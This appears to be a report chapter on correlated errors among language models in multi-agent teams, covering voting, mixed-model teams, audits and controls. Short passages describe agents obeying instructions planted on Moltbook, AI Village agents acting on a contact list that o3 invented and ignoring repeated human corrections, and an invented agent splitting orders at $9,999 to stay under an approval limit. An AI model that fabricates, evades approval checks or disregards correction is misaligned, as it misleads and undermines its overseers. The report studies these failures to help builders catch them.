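A builder could instead give the review to another company's model, but this helps only somewhat. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of numerical quantities. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula for the effective number of agents, 30 answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent answers, and 30 answers from different models would be worth about 1.7.

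Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar pattern in teams that debate. Mixing models raised the highest effective number a team could reach from 1.18 to 1.86 on one benchmark, and from 1.74 to 2.85 on the benchmark where mixing helped most.

### Why different models err together

Companies train their models largely on the same public internet. If most programs on it treat every day as 24 hours long, models from every company will learn to do the same.

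In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests two further causes. Companies train their models on human feedback in similar ways, which may give the models similar habits, such as overconfidence. Nearly all the models also use the same basic architecture, the transformer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies may build on the same published model or train one model on another's outputs (distillation). They also test their models on the same benchmarks, so the same weaknesses can go unnoticed.

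These causes are plausible, but it's hard to say how much each contributes, because companies reveal little about their training. The evidence on preference training, for example, is mixed. Begin and colleagues found that preference training made copies of one model err together more often. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three different open-weight models as judges, and the correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

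Joint failure also predates today's language models. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an analysis of commercial systems for text, images and speech from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On all 11 datasets, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than they would by chance. When one company improved its system, the change mostly helped people whom the other systems already served well.

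### When two models are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of whether different models make independent mistakes. (They are not the Kim group that compared team arrangements.) For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

The answers came from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and the other, HELM, by Stanford.

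| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The chance rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no public link between the two models, but it's hard to see how they could match so closely without a common origin or a mistake in the leaderboard's records.

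A regression on the HELM data predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will match 60% of the time. The prediction rises by 2 percentage points if the models come from the same company, and by 13.5 if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Origin matters more on Hugging Face, where a shared company adds 6.6 points and a shared architecture adds 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy adds 5.

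Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether they will make different mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) predicted that an auditor from a different model family would share fewer errors with the original judge, but it did not. The larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba made errors more similar to those of Google's Gemma than to those of the smaller Qwen model.

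But comparing models with random guessing makes them look more alike than they are, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose models that miss a question choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two models that choose independently will match 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), rather than the 33% expected from random guessing. This may also partly explain why accurate models match more often. They have ruled out the implausible options, so the questions they still miss are those with a very tempting wrong answer.

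In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. But both models are compared with the same human rating, so an odd rating makes both count as wrong in the same direction.

### Three forecasters and three judges

Different models also make correlated errors in forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

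Some of the questions closed as early as 2019, so the models may have seen the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence. Leaving these out barely changed the average correlation (0.78, compared with 0.77). This check can't detect questions whose outcomes only one or two of the models had seen, but leaked answers don't seem to explain the correlation.

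The way Spiro measures error is a bigger concern. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing about a set of events, half of which will happen. Each independently picks a random number around 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. When an event happens, both forecasts are usually too low, and when it doesn't, both are usually too high. Their errors have a correlation of

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15²) ≈ 0.92,

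although their forecasts have nothing in common. A high correlation can therefore simply mean that the events were hard to predict.

The real models were close to this situation. On the unflagged questions, their average squared errors were between 0.21 and 0.25, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Spiro contrasts the models' correlations with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

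Hossain and colleagues had three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge which of two responses was better in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for AI judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Three independent judges this accurate would reach about 98% by majority vote, but these three reached 93.3%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

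### Are the questions just hard?

All models, like all people, do worse on hard questions, so these models may make mistakes on the same questions without having a flaw in common.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) gives the best-known figures for the view that different models tend to make the same mistakes. The website Future Shock published the analysis, which isn't peer reviewed, in August 2026. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median pair of models had a chance-adjusted agreement (CAPA) of 0.498, which looks like strong evidence of a shared flaw.

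Zinner then fitted a statistical model that scores each question on how hard it is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. These scores, together with each model's ability, predict how often two models should fail together. After accounting for these predictions, the median correlation was −0.018, so most of the joint failure was as expected if the models simply found the same questions hard. When ten models answered 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained.

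The two headline figures, 0.498 and −0.018, measure different things, so the difference between them is not a decrease. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models had enough shared questions for the analysis.

A more basic problem is that the method estimates a question's difficulty from how often the models fail it. Suppose every model has learnt that a day is always 24 hours long. They will all fail a question about the clock changes, and the method will attribute those failures to the question's difficulty instead of the shared misconception. Even copies of one model can look independent after this kind of adjustment. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that the correlation between two answers from the same model fell from 0.91 to between −0.01 and 0.03 once the model's average error on each question in that run was subtracted.

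Zinner's result suggests that particular pairs of models have little in common beyond what nearly all models share. It can't show whether nearly all models share a misconception or just find the same questions difficult.

Separating these requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the same models. Hossain and colleagues used the failures of weaker open-weight models. After they adjusted for these failures, the average correlation between leading models was almost unchanged on RewardBench (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on a second dataset. The RewardBench result is only weak evidence against the difficulty objection, because the adjustment could hardly have changed much there. The errors of leading and weaker models had a correlation of only 0.07 on that dataset, so the weaker models' failures barely predict where the leading models fail.

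Still, leading models fail together on questions that weaker models don't find especially hard, which is odd. They may share a quirk that weaker models lack, or the answer key may be wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge also made independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs, each judge's measured accuracy would be about 92% and the judges' measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues checked for label errors by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they ran this check on the open-weight judges, which are already wrong more than a third of the time, so a few extra wrong labels have little effect on the correlation.

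### Which pairs fail together most?

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that the choice of models to combine has a small effect on joint failure, even when the models are equally accurate. Difficulty and accuracy therefore don't explain all joint failure.

They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how different the models' writing was by compressing it. A compression program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two similar texts take up less space when compressed together. If *C* is the compressed length, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

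[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Two texts that compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,600 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes of each text, repeated the measurement, and used the result to remove any distance that came only from how often each character appears.

They compared these distances with how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, adjusting for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. On all ten, models shared fewer wrong answers when their writing differed more. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The measure of excess shared errors fell by about half, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different.

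The association is weak, since a correlation of −0.216 explains only about 5% of the variation in ranks. It also depends on the correction, because the uncorrected distance had a slight correlation in the opposite direction. Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams of dissimilar models do better. A builder could still use writing samples to find pairs worth testing. Similarity of meaning, the more obvious thing to compare, was not useful for this on its own.

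*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that accurate models make similar mistakes, but the way it measures overlap could explain the result. It tested 12 models on commonsense questions with a misleading detail. The weaker models failed mostly the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest, had the least overlap with the others. The paper calculates overlap by dividing the number of questions both models fail by the number that at least one fails. If one model fails 10 questions and another fails 50, their overlap can't exceed 20%, so a strong model will look unusual even if the others also fail every question it fails.

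### Does the cause matter to a builder?

A shared failure hurts a team's vote equally whatever caused it. In the 100-question example, the copies' errors are uncorrelated after adjusting for difficulty, but a vote of five still scores only 81%. The limit in *Odds Law* on the votes of large teams also applies whatever the shared cause is.

According to Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), if all the models are wrong on the same share β of the questions, any method that picks one of their answers can be right on a share of at most 1 − β. This limit applies to voting and to routers, which choose a model for each question.

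The correlations between pairs of models' errors don't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions. On a quarter of the questions all three are wrong, and on the rest exactly one is wrong, each model equally often. The errors of any two models then have a correlation of zero, and the majority is right 75% of the time. Suppose instead that all three are right on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are wrong on the rest, each pair equally often. The correlations are still zero and at least one model is always right, but the majority is right only 25% of the time.

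Chen measured β directly, using 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 17 (5.2%), though that is a small number and a few of those problems may have faulty answer keys. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when they were multiple choice, but every model failed ten of them when Chen removed the options. Guessing probably explains some of the difference, since with four options and dozens of models, at least one will nearly always guess correctly.

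A right answer from one model is also of little use if nobody can tell that it's right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Chen tried four kinds of router for choosing among a separate set of 15 models. The best router achieved only 9% of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought, and that could be due to chance.

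A builder who wants to fix the problem needs to know its cause, because different models can still read the same bad material. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models on deciding how bets should be settled. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a vote among them would have been right about 91% of the time. It was right 82.9% of the time, typically because the evidence they had all retrieved was unclear or misleading. The refund specification that left out "from delivery" would cause the same trouble for coders built on three different models.

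In a follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) gave eight AI services damaged information to repair. They failed about equally often whether they all received the same damaged version or each received one drawn at random (59.9% and 59.2%). But all eight failed on 7.0% of the items when they had the same version, compared with 4.6% when the versions were drawn at random. This study isn't peer reviewed either, and its results didn't meet the standard set in advance for confirming its hypothesis. If the result holds up, a builder who looked only at each model's average performance would miss the increase in shared failures.

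### Do mixed teams beat the best model?

A mixed team could be worthwhile even if its models' mistakes are only partly independent. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers. The models in the first layer answer the question, and those in each later layer read all the previous layer's answers and write improved ones. A team of only open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges the quality of answers, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

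That comparison sets many model calls against a single model, so it can't show whether the variety or the extra work helped. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, therefore combined several answers from the best model alone. This beat mixing models by 6.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by an average of 3.8% across several knowledge, code and mathematics benchmarks. They found that results depended heavily on the quality of the answers being combined, and that mixing models usually lowered that quality. They also identified some situations in which mixing could help.

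*When Agents Disagree* (2026) offers another reason for the conflicting results. Both studies used a model to merge the answers into a new one, and neither tried another way of reaching the final answer. Variety helps only if the last step separates good answers from bad ones. Otherwise, a weak model's answer may make the final answer worse than a strong model's own.

More recent comparisons found a small advantage for mixed models under the right conditions. Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer each from three models, chosen from six whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 86.5%. The mixed teams scored 2.7 points higher on average and won in all 60 splits of the data, but the splits reuse the same answers, so they aren't 60 separate confirmations. On mathematics problems, the advantage was 2 points and could have been chance. Both sides used three answers, but their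 costs may have differed because models vary in price and in how much they write.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also found that mixed teams beat teams of the same size built on the best single model on a test of formal logic, even when the single-model agents had varied instructions.

Whether mixing models appears to help can depend on the baseline. *PACE* (2026) re-examined an earlier study in which debating agents used either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random. The mixed version beat the average of the two single-model versions in all the debate frameworks. It beat the better single-model version in three frameworks but lost to it in a fourth, AgentVerse. The study also had no baseline that used the same amount of compute. For a builder who can afford the better model, the comparison with that model is more useful than the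 comparison with the average.

### Variety costs accuracy

Mixing usually means adding models that are less accurate than the best one, and this can cancel the benefit even if their mistakes are independent. Suppose the best model is right 90% of the time and two others 75%, and all three err independently. The majority is right when the best model is right and at least one of the others agrees, or when the best model is wrong and both of the others are right:

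0.9 × (1 − 0.25²) + 0.1 × 0.75² = 0.90.

The vote is exactly as accurate as the best model alone but takes three times as many calls. If the other two models were right 80% of the time, the vote would reach 93%, and if all three were right 90% of the time, it would reach 97%. The gains would generally be smaller if the models' errors were correlated.

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) gives a general limit for two models. If their average accuracy is *m* and the gap between them is Δ, then always picking the right answer when only one of them has it improves on the better model by at most

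min(*m*, 1 − *m*) − Δ/2.

Combining two models that are each right 80% of the time could raise accuracy by up to 20 points. If one is right 85% of the time and the other 75%, the limit is 15 points above the better model. So for the same average accuracy, each point of difference between the models lowers the largest possible gain by half a point.

A mixed team's vote often fails to beat its best member. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed every possible team of three from 30 models answering exam questions. The vote beat the team's best member in only 10% of the 4,060 teams. The share rose to 19% when Kim used half of the questions to pick the best member and the other half to test it, which is closer to a builder's position. In Chen's similar test with 15 models, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member on hard questions.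 These results include many teams that no sensible builder would choose, with one strong model and two weak ones.

The results for programming are closer to the refund example. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems. Programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model, but voting helped less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent, and no team beat the best single model.

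A team's accuracy depends on more than how independent its models' mistakes are. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three most accurate judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones, but their vote was right 93.3% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that picking the most accurate models is best when errors are fully independent. Model errors aren't fully independent, so a slightly weaker model can be the better choice if it fails on different questions. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), teams selected for both accuracy and different mistakes beat teams selected for accuracy alone.

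Mixing models can also make it harder for agents to work together, because different models may have different habits. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), all six mixed teams coordinated less well than the same models did in single-model teams, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, although most did better on the basic tasks. A coding agent and a testing agent that use different companies' models might assume different date formats, where two copies of one model would have agreed.

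Builders also mix models to save money. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a three-agent search team used a 7-billion-parameter model for checking and a 3-billion-parameter model for searching and answering. It performed about as well as a team that used the larger model throughout and cost 41.8% less to run.

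## How can builders detect and reduce these failures?

Before changing a team's models or the way its agents talk, a builder needs to know how the team fails. In 2025, Reid and colleagues set out a method for finding this out when one organisation controls every agent. They look for six kinds of failure:

- In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes a mistake and later agents build on it.
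- In a communication failure, an agent leaves out something another agent needs, or the two understand the same words differently.
- In monoculture collapse, agents built on the same or similar models all fail on the same input.
- Conformity bias leads agents to adopt and reinforce each other's errors.
- An agent with a deficient theory of mind doesn't consider what another agent knows or is about to do.
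- Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents pursue separate targets and the organisation as a whole does worse.

The last two can occur even if every agent does its own job well. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer where one agent predicts a craze for old games consoles and tells two others. One orders a huge stock while the other raises the price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell. In another invented case, an agent that must save cash requires approval for orders above $10,000, so an agent that must keep goods in stock places many orders of $9,999.

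### From simulation to real use

Agents that work well separately may not work well together, so Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole team, in four stages.

The first stage is simulation, in which the real agents act in an artificial environment. The builder can run the same situation many times, reword the instructions, cut off a tool or plant a faulty agent, and watch the effects develop over many rounds. Simulation is a good way to discover what can go wrong, but a poor way to estimate how often it will happen in practice, because it leaves out much of the real setting.

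To allow for this, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of runs fail and the factor is 3, the builder plans for 6%. Their only guidance on choosing the factor is that it should be larger when the simulation is less realistic, so the 6% is little more than a cautious guess. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, there is a 90% chance it won't appear in 100 runs.

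Builders can next test the agents in a sandbox, where they work under realistic conditions but can't affect anything outside. This can show whether the agents cope with the real tools and with untidy documents. However, a sandbox is hard to match to a particular workplace, so failures that depend on that workplace's customers or habits may not appear.

In a pilot, the team then does real work on a small scale, with extra supervision. The supervision limits the harm, but it can hide coordination failures, because people may clear up misunderstandings that the agents would later face alone. The last stage, full deployment with monitoring, can reveal rare failures and ones that nobody predicted, but only after they have happened in real use. If an agent's model changes, the builder has to test again.

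Builders also have to interpret the logs. A language model can do most of the reading, but Reid and colleagues advise comparing its judgments with people's, and repeating the comparison whenever the team of agents changes significantly. They warn that an agent's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer.

They describe all this as emerging practice. The case for it rests on reasoning and invented examples, not on evidence that teams tested this way fail less often.

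### When the other agent belongs to someone else

In August 2026 the Australian government published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up it had commissioned from the Gradient Institute. The report distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations let their agents interact under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet, where no authority governs them all. A builder can apply the most controls on its own in the first situation and the fewest in the third.

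For example, a buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. The message would pass a format check. Neither company can inspect the other's agent, and once the supplier has acted on the order, the buyer can't undo it alone. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the companies define such terms in their agreement, test their agents together and decide in advance how to settle disputes.

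Two companies can also create a same-model team by accident if both buy from the same AI supplier. Neither would know unless their agreement required them to disclose which models they use.

Agents that read outside material also face deliberate attacks. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. An agent that obeys may pass the instructions on. In one proposed defence, an agent that cannot take actions paraphrases outside text before any other agent reads it.

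Much of this is preparation for the future. Reid and colleagues consulted companies and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to each other in mid-2026, except in programming tools that start several agents at once.

### Which controls have evidence behind them?

Reid and colleagues present their 2026 controls as options, not requirements. The table compares some of the main ones with the available evidence.

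| Control | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fixed formats for messages between agents | Engineers' experience and a study of one kind of team, but no figure for failures prevented |
| Agents answer before seeing each other's answers | Indirect: in Choi and colleagues' tests, voting without discussion beat debate on average |
| One agent argues against the majority | Tested by Li and colleagues: helped GPT-4.1, badly hurt Gemini-2.5-Flash |
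| Different roles or prompts | Tested by Begin and colleagues: errors less correlated, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Different models | Tested: fewer shared errors, but often a less accurate team |
| Checking messages before passing them on | Tested by Xie and colleagues on planted errors: 89% to 94% of runs stayed clean |
| Labelling shared files with their origin | No test cited |
| Limits on reviewers' workload | No test cited |
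| Shared definitions and joint tests between organisations | No test cited |

The case for using different models also includes a misleading figure. Reid and colleagues write that Kim, Garg and colleagues evaluated over 350 models and found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The 60% comes from the smaller of the two leaderboards Kim, Garg and colleagues used, which had 71 models. On the larger one, the rate was 42.3%.

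A case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, shows why builders might label shared files and why labels might not be enough. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

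Mixing models didn't prevent this. A label saying that Claude Sonnet had created the file without a source might have helped, but agents that ignored repeated corrections from people might have ignored the label too.

### How to audit a team for shared mistakes

In 2025, Reid and colleagues proposed a simple test for shared blind spots. In their hypothetical fraud-detection team, the builder would give all five agents the same transactions and measure how similar their answers are. But agents also agree when they are all correct. Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing agreement on familiar and new kinds of fraud, but the agents may all miss the new kinds just because they are harder to spot. To distinguish a shared blind spot from these other explanations, the builder needs the correct answer to every item and an estimate of its difficulty.

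Suppose the online shop wants to know how many of the coder's mistakes the tester would catch. It takes 200 past refund requests and works out the correct outcome of each.

First, each agent handles every request alone, with its usual instructions and tools. Running each request several times helps separate consistent mistakes from occasional ones. The shop records which requests each agent gets wrong and what wrong answer it gives, because a tester that makes the same mistake as the coder will pass the coder's work.

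Say each agent usually gets 20 requests wrong, and both get the same 12 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected number of joint failures would be 200 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2. But some requests are harder than others. Suppose the shop's experienced staff rate 160 requests as routine and 40 as hard, and each agent gets 4 of the routine ones and 16 of the hard ones wrong. The expected number is then

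160 × (4/160)² + 40 × (16/40)² = 6.5.

Difficulty explains some of the joint failures, but probably not all 12. To check whether chance could explain the rest, the shop can repeatedly shuffle one agent's results among requests of equal difficulty and count the joint failures after each shuffle. Here, fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would produce 12 or more.

The difficulty ratings should come from people, because ratings based on the team's own failures could hide a shared misconception. But people and models may find different things hard.

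Next, the shop can run the tester on a different model with about the same accuracy. If the joint failures fall from 12 to six or seven, sharing a model was probably part of the cause.

Finally, the shop repeats the audit with the inputs the agents would share in real work. Both agents get the planner's specification, which says only "refund within 30 days", instead of the full returns policy. If joint failures rise from 12 to 25, the specification is probably causing the extra 13, and a better specification will help more than a different model. Zinner's experiment with damaged information is a reason to include this step.

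Whatever their cause, the 12 joint failures mean the tester would probably miss about 60% of the coder's mistakes. The audit adapts methods that researchers have used to compare models on benchmarks, and no one has yet shown how well it predicts the failures of a working team.

### Checks that don't depend on a language model

A better tester might reduce the overlap, but a check that uses no language model can avoid it altogether. Calendar software counts the hours in a day by fixed rules, so it handles clock changes correctly whatever the coder's model has learnt about them. In one of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and three other agents then buy materials, reorganise a factory and book trucks. A simple rule that stops any order ten times larger than usual would also catch the error, even if every agent found the figure plausible.

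Such a check is independent only if its expected results come from somewhere other than the model. If the tester writes tests that assume every day is 24 hours long, running them won't reveal that the assumption is wrong. Sumner's test suite was valuable partly because it existed before Claude rewrote Bun.

The other kinds of check have similar limits. A database lookup returns the recorded delivery date, which may itself be wrong. A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. But if the specification leaves out "from delivery", a program that counts from the wrong day can still pass.

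In many fields, no such check exists for the main question. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual because a computer can verify much of the output. Legal work needs a qualified person's judgement, and a long-term plan may have no right answer to check it against. A builder can still check parts of the work, such as whether a legal case an agent cites exists, but not whether the argument built on it is sound.

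### Twenty-one portfolios and one judge

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system that combines fixed calculations with a model's judgement. Its 44 agents decide how an institution should divide its money among 18 types of investment, including shares, government bonds and gold. One agent assesses the economy, and others estimate the return on each type of investment. Then 21 agents each propose a portfolio using a different method, such as investing equally in every type or minimising risk. They review each other's proposals and vote on them, and a final agent, the CIO (chief investment officer), combines the portfolios.

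Ordinary code does all the arithmetic, so the results don't depend on which model calls it. The formulas would still give different portfolios if the 21 agents and the CIO agent ran on one model. Ang and colleagues say the risk is in the judging, where shared errors could turn 21 methods into "a single hidden bet".

An agent also uses judgement before the portfolio calculations. For fast-growing US companies, the listed methods estimated returns of between 3.2% and 13.3% a year. An automatic blend gave 8.2%, and the agent judging the methods chose 6.2%. A fixed rule requires the agent's choice to lie within the methods' range, but this range is so wide that the rule hardly limits the agent.

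Ang and colleagues list seven such judgements, for six kinds of shares and for property funds. The agents lowered six of the return estimates and left one unchanged. Ang and colleagues see this as scepticism about expensive investments, since the most expensive one received the largest cut. They acknowledge that the agents might simply be pessimistic, but report no permanent pessimism in runs on past data. If the agents share a model, the six cuts could all come from one bias, which would affect every method that uses the estimates.

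The CIO agent then gave more weight to portfolios close to the average of all 21, treating agreement between methods as a sign of robustness. But the methods all use the same estimates of risk, and many also use the same estimates of returns, so some of their agreement comes from these shared inputs. One agent is assigned to propose a portfolio as unlike the others as possible. Eighteen agents ranked that portfolio last, and it received 2.7% of the final weight. The agent that proposes it also starts from the shared estimates, so it can't correct an error in them.

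Ang and colleagues suggest running the system again with several companies' models but don't report doing so. A builder could also keep the calculations fixed and change only the model that makes the judgments. After enough runs to account for random variation, the remaining difference between the portfolios would show how much the result depends on the model. The paper presents one run, from March 2026, as an illustration, so it provides no evidence that the portfolio will perform well or that the review process catches shared errors.

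### The price of checking

These checks take computation. In the portfolio system, each of the 21 agents reviews two others, which makes 42 reviews, but there would be 420 if each reviewed all the others. The refund audit would take 2,000 runs with five runs per request, and another 2,000 with the shared specification. Xie and colleagues' filter that used the fewest tokens per usable result still used about two thirds more than having agents review their own work. For a task that one agent already does well, the extra computation may outweigh the benefit of having a team.

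Checking also slows the work down. Rounds of discussion before a decision help agents pool their knowledge but delay the answer, and waiting for a person's approval can take far longer. Reid and colleagues recommend automatically approving low-risk, reversible actions and limiting how much each person reviews. When the work exceeds that limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

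Even reviewers with enough time may trust the agents too much. Ang and colleagues warn that an investment committee might approve the CIO agent's memo without examining its reasoning. The memo flags key assumptions, but the agent that made the decision also chooses which ones to flag.

This concern rests largely on research into people supervising aircraft and industrial machinery. Reid and colleagues cite a 1997 paper on automation and a 2022 review of overreliance on AI, while Ang and colleagues cite a paper from 2000. Neither group measured whether reviewers become less careful when they see several agents agree. Becoming less careful would be a natural mistake, because agreement between independent experts is good evidence.

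Builders can test whether agreement among agents makes human reviewers less likely to catch errors. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known errors to the work that people review and counting how many they catch. The builder could tell some reviewers that all the agents agreed and others that one agent objected. If reviewers catch, for example, 70% of the errors after an objection but only 40% when they think the agents agreed, the builder should hide the agents' votes until the reviewer has decided.
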